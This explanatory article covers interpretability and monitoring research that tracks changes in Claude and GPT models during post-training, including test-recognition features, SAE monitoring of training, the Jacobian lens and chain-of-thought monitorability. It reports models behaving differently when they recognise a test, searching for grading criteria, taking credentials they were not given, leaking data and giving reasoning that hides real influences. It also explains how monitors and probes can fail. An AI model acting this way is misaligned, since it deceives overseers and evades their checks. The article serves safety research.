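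The researchers ran both snapshots on eight sets of text and ranked the latents by how much their average activation had risen. Some sets contained scenarios designed to tempt the model into misconduct, such as blackmail or falsifying records. Latents for fake or suspicious content, fictional content and machine-generated text were among the ten whose activation rose most on these scenarios. Hardly any latents changed on random pretraining documents, while many changed on ordinary chat questions, though most of those responded to the formatting of the conversation.

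The latents may have grown because the final model more often writes that a scenario looks like a test, and they respond to those words. However, they also grew on one set of artificial workplace scenarios where the researchers measured only the prompts. Those scenarios closely resembled some that Anthropic had used in training, so the model may have learned to recognise that particular kind. Anthropic suspects that the model could already recognise tests near the start of post-training, and that this recognition only became more prominent. It cites a finding by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) that the model, when asked directly whether it was being tested, was not much better at telling than earlier models. If Anthropic is right, post-training made existing features more active, as many fine-tuning studies have found.

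To test whether the features affected behaviour, the researchers steered the final model away from 14 directions related to fiction or testing. They had found four of these directions by comparing the snapshots and the other ten by other methods.

| Test | Responses that mention a test, normally | Misaligned actions, normally | Misaligned actions, with one direction suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
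| Workplace scenarios | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Suppressing ten random latents at the same strength produced no misaligned actions in the workplace scenarios, so disturbing the model does not by itself explain the effect. Even with a direction suppressed, the model behaved better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, which took misaligned actions in about 11% of the workplace scenarios and over 40% of the sabotage tests. Recognising the tests therefore seems to explain only part of the improvement.

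When the researchers repeated the experiment on an earlier snapshot, suppressing the latents raised the rate of misaligned actions more than it had in the final model. The latents had grown stronger during post-training, yet the final model's good behaviour depended on them less. Someone who tracked only the activations might have concluded that it depended on them more.

The card also compares Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4, but through their outputs. The researchers exaggerated the difference between the scores that the two models gave each possible next token:

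amplified score = new + α(new − old)

If the new model gives a token a score of 2 and the old one gives it 1, setting α to 1 produces a score of 3. Text generated from the amplified scores more often mentioned being tested, and often mentioned it earlier, than text from Sonnet 4.5 itself. This method can compare two generations without matching their features, but it can't show where in the model the difference lies.

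### Monitoring features during a training run

For Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, Anthropic used an SAE to monitor post-training. Researchers chose concepts such as reward hacking, deception and distress, and found latents that matched them. They periodically sampled transcripts from training and flagged any in which a latent's highest activation was above the 99th percentile of a calibration set. A pipeline built on Claude then sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and removed uninteresting ones, such as those where the model was only reading about deception. People reviewed the most worrying groups.

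Sorting is necessary because a threshold at the 99th percentile flags about one ordinary transcript in 100. A million transcripts would produce about 10,000 flags for each latent even if nothing was wrong. Like a probe's warning threshold, this one can become outdated if a latent becomes more active across all text.

In one flagged transcript, a latent for strategic manipulation became active while the model searched the file system for the criteria that would decide its grade. In another, the model had to delete some files, but a mistake in the training setup left it without the tool to do so. It emptied the files instead, and a latent for guilt over wrongdoing was active as it did. The solution was valid, but Anthropic worried that rewarding it might teach the model to ignore restrictions more generally, and checking only the final answer would have missed this problem.

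The company sometimes fixed training problems that the monitoring revealed, but it never used the activations as a direct training signal, which should help keep the latents informative.

The researchers also compared the pretrained model with the post-trained one. Directions for emotions were about as active in both, but directions for careful and rigorous character traits were more active in the post-trained model. They gave both models transcripts that stopped just before a misaligned action and let them continue. The post-trained model cheated on tasks and exceeded its instructions more often, but it was modestly less likely to conceal things or take destructive actions.

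They had little success linking these changes to particular features. The causal effects of individual features often changed during post-training and had no clear relation to the changes in the features' activity. For example, a feature might lower the chance of a bad action by 3 percentage points per unit of activity in the old model, but by only 1 point in the new one. If its activity doubled from 1 unit to 2, its total effect would shrink from 3 points to 2, but a monitor that measured only activity would wrongly indicate that the safeguard had become stronger.

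Stronger activation of a worrying feature does not always mean worse behaviour. In one transcript, the model searched a computer's memory for credentials it had not received. Weakening a latent for unsafe code made the model continue with ordinary methods, while moderately strengthening it made the model more likely to refuse the task as unsafe. Both changes reduced the search for credentials. Anthropic suggests that such latents encode both the content of an action and a negative judgement of it.

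Sometimes it was easier to trace a change to the training data. Searching for key phrases from a misaligned action could turn up training examples that had reinforced very similar actions. Anthropic also describes a more general tool, the natural language autoencoder, which trains Claude to describe its own activations in words. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and these descriptions helped researchers find the training data that caused this.

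For Mythos Preview, the company trained an earlier version of the model to write such descriptions. It warns that they can include invented details, and puts more trust in concepts that recur over several tokens. Such a tool could also become outdated as the model's representations change. Its errors could then be harder to recognise than a misleading number from an outdated probe, because its descriptions might still be fluent and plausible.

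In a later card, Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is significantly more likely than earlier models to mention being tested, and that its internal representations seem to largely distinguish tests from real use. In the card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic concludes from interpretability analyses that the model represents some of its reckless actions as transgressions while it performs them. Similar concerns recur across models, but to establish that the same feature persists, researchers would have to match latents between the models' dictionaries.

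### The Jacobian lens

A tool that labels every direction with a word from the model's vocabulary could avoid part of this matching problem. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, introduces such a tool, the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. The lens estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to write, immediately or later in the text.

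Let h be the activation at layer ℓ and token t. A small change in h affects the final layer's activation at that token and at later ones. The Jacobian is the matrix of these effects, with one entry for each pair of numbers in the two activations. Gurnee and colleagues average it over token positions and 1,000 prompts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t for t′ ≥ t

They then multiply any activation by this matrix and apply the model's ordinary readout, W:

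lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J_ℓ h))

Here norm rescales the activation as the model normally does before its readout, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words.

The averaging matters because a representation can have different effects in different prompts. A representation of France may promote "Paris" when the question is about a capital and "euro" when it is about a currency. Averaging over many prompts reduces these specific effects and leaves a general tendency to mention France.

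In a toy model with two numbers per activation, the lens directions might be (1, 0) for "fake", (−1, 0) for "real" and (0, 1) for "Paris". Without rescaling, an activation of (2, 0.5) scores 2, −2 and 0.5 for these words, so the lens returns "fake". If further training rotates the whole plane a quarter turn counterclockwise, the activation becomes (−0.5, 2), and the old lens gives "Paris" the highest score. A lens recalculated for the new model has the directions (0, 1), (0, −1) and (−1, 0), and it gives the original scores.

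The J-lens can therefore become outdated like any other tool, but recalculating it requires no labelled examples. Its directions also keep the same names as long as the models share a vocabulary. A direction called "fake" could still have a different role in the new model, so researchers still need causal tests.

Only a few lens directions are strongly active at any moment. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of activations that are sums of a few of these directions with positive weights. They compare it to the "global workspace" in a theory from neuroscience, a limited store of information that many parts of the brain can use. They take no position on whether language models have experiences.

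Researchers found some of the evidence by reading the J-space. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five after being told to "introspect deeply", words such as "halfway" and "thoughts" ranked highly in the lens, although the model wrote only the numbers. Interventions provide stronger evidence. According to Anthropic, when researchers blocked the J-space, Claude still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts but could no longer do more complex reasoning. In alignment tests, removing representations such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes revealed malicious behaviour, much as suppressing SAE latents did in Sonnet 4.5.

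The paper also compares a base model with its post-trained version. The base model mostly lacked the assistant's reactions to a user's message. After post-training, words related to empathy or safety appeared in the J-space while the model was still reading the message. When researchers forced the model to begin an answer that went against its preferences, the lens showed "BUT". Because the comparison covers only the model before and after post-training, it shows that the change happened but not when.

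In another experiment, the researchers trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even without interruptions, and words such as "honest" appeared in the J-space. Removing those representations largely reversed the improvement, so the model was using them. But once such training has put "honest" in a model's J-space, an auditor who finds the word there with the lens has weaker evidence that the model is being honest.

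The lens works only for concepts with a single-token name, although the researchers describe extensions for longer phrases. Its output is mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the layers, and in the last few layers it mainly shows the next word. Gurnee and colleagues consider it an incomplete picture of the workspace.

### Written reasoning as a separate source of evidence

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Monitors can read it without access to activations. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that Astra's reasoning is less useful to monitors than that of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

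OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the measurement. Astra performs a task, and a second model tries to answer a question about what it did, such as whether a hint changed its answer or whether it cheated on a coding test. The score, called g-mean², is the squared geometric mean of two rates:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

A monitor that detects 80% of cheating cases and clears 90% of honest ones scores 0.72. A monitor that flags every case as cheating scores 0, because it clears none of the honest ones.

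Astra's average score was lower than Sol's for most reasoning lengths when the monitor had only the written reasoning, and generally lower when it had the actions as well. Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote less, and sometimes almost nothing. In several tests, the gap largely closed when researchers compared reasoning of similar length. It remained in two tests, including one with health questions in which a patient's opinion influenced Astra's answer but the written reasoning contained what looked like an independent justification.

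Astra scored higher than Sol when the monitor saw only actions, but not always because it was more open. In one test, both models leaked the same confidential figures, but Astra hid them in a more conspicuous place. GPT-5.6 Sol was also used as the monitor, and it may have been better at interpreting reasoning in its own style. OpenAI attributes most of one remaining gap to the monitor's threshold for calling reasoning suspicious.

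The change may partly reflect greater ability. UK AISI measured how difficult a mathematics problem each model could solve without writing any reasoning, expressed as a time horizon. The horizon was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for Sol, though Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. Astra is also much better than Sol at controlling what its reasoning contains when instructed to, and this ability increased during reinforcement learning. OpenAI is still investigating the cause but is fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on the reasoning by grading it.

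A probe might detect an influence that a model leaves out of its written reasoning, because the model still computes an activation at every layer for every token. In one of the Sonnet 4.5 experiments, the model refused to delete incriminating files and did not mention a test. When researchers suppressed a direction in its activations related to testing, it deleted them. This suggests that recognising the test had affected the model's behaviour without appearing in the text, although Anthropic notes that the intervention may also have damaged its reasoning.

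Conversely, a rotation of the activations can stop a probe from working without changing the written reasoning. Unlike a probe, written reasoning also needs no refitting when a model is updated. A developer who tracks both over successive rounds would be more likely to notice when one stops working. The fall in Astra's scores does not show that its internal representations changed in any particular way, because all these measurements used text and actions. OpenAI says the results underline the need for auditing methods beyond written reasoning, and its system card lists activation monitoring among the alternatives under investigation.

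### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can't check the accuracy of the labels on Claude's latents without its weights, and language models wrote most of the labels for Sonnet 4.5. The Jacobian lens is easier to test because it works on any open model. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on one such model, and the website Neuronpedia offers lens results for several. These can show whether the method works in general, but not whether Anthropic's findings about Claude are correct.

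The comparisons also cover few points in training. Two snapshots of Sonnet 4.5 are too few to tell whether a feature grew steadily, jumped, or rose and then partly fell. In the AlphaZero study, researchers could answer such questions for chess concepts because they had many checkpoints and a second run. Without a second run of Claude's post-training, or a matched control, one can't tell which changes would happen again or which part of the training caused them.

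Selection is another problem. The Mythos Preview card presents a few of many monitored transcripts, and its analyses used various early versions of the model, which may not represent the final one. Developers also choose the tests, the steering strengths and often the judge model. For Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic chose the strengths by trial and error to get the largest effect without making the model incoherent. The control with random latents makes that choice less worrying, and other developers could adopt it.

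Outside evaluators have had some access, mostly to models' behaviour. OpenAI says that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version of Astra and could read its reasoning on two of those days. Apollo could not read GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, so it compared Astra with the older GPT-5.5. Astra mentioned being tested so often that Apollo did not consider Astra's low rate of misbehaviour substantial evidence either way. UK AISI did not complete its tests of how easily monitors could follow Astra through longer tasks.

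Anthropic invited several experts to respond to the J-space paper and published their responses as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Two of them, Dehaene and Naccache, developed the neuroscientific theory that inspired the work. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they explain that they exchanged several rounds of questions with one of the researchers, and that the paper changed partly in response. Their questions probably improved the paper, but the exchange is closer to peer review than to independent replication.

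Security is one reason for keeping checkpoints private. OpenAI encrypts Astra's checkpoints and has tightened access to them because the model can carry out cyberattacks. These controls make theft harder, but they also limit independent research into how the model changed. Developers could still publish measurements without releasing any weights. For example, they could report how active a fixed set of latents was on public prompts at ten or twenty checkpoints, along with the results of steering at each one.
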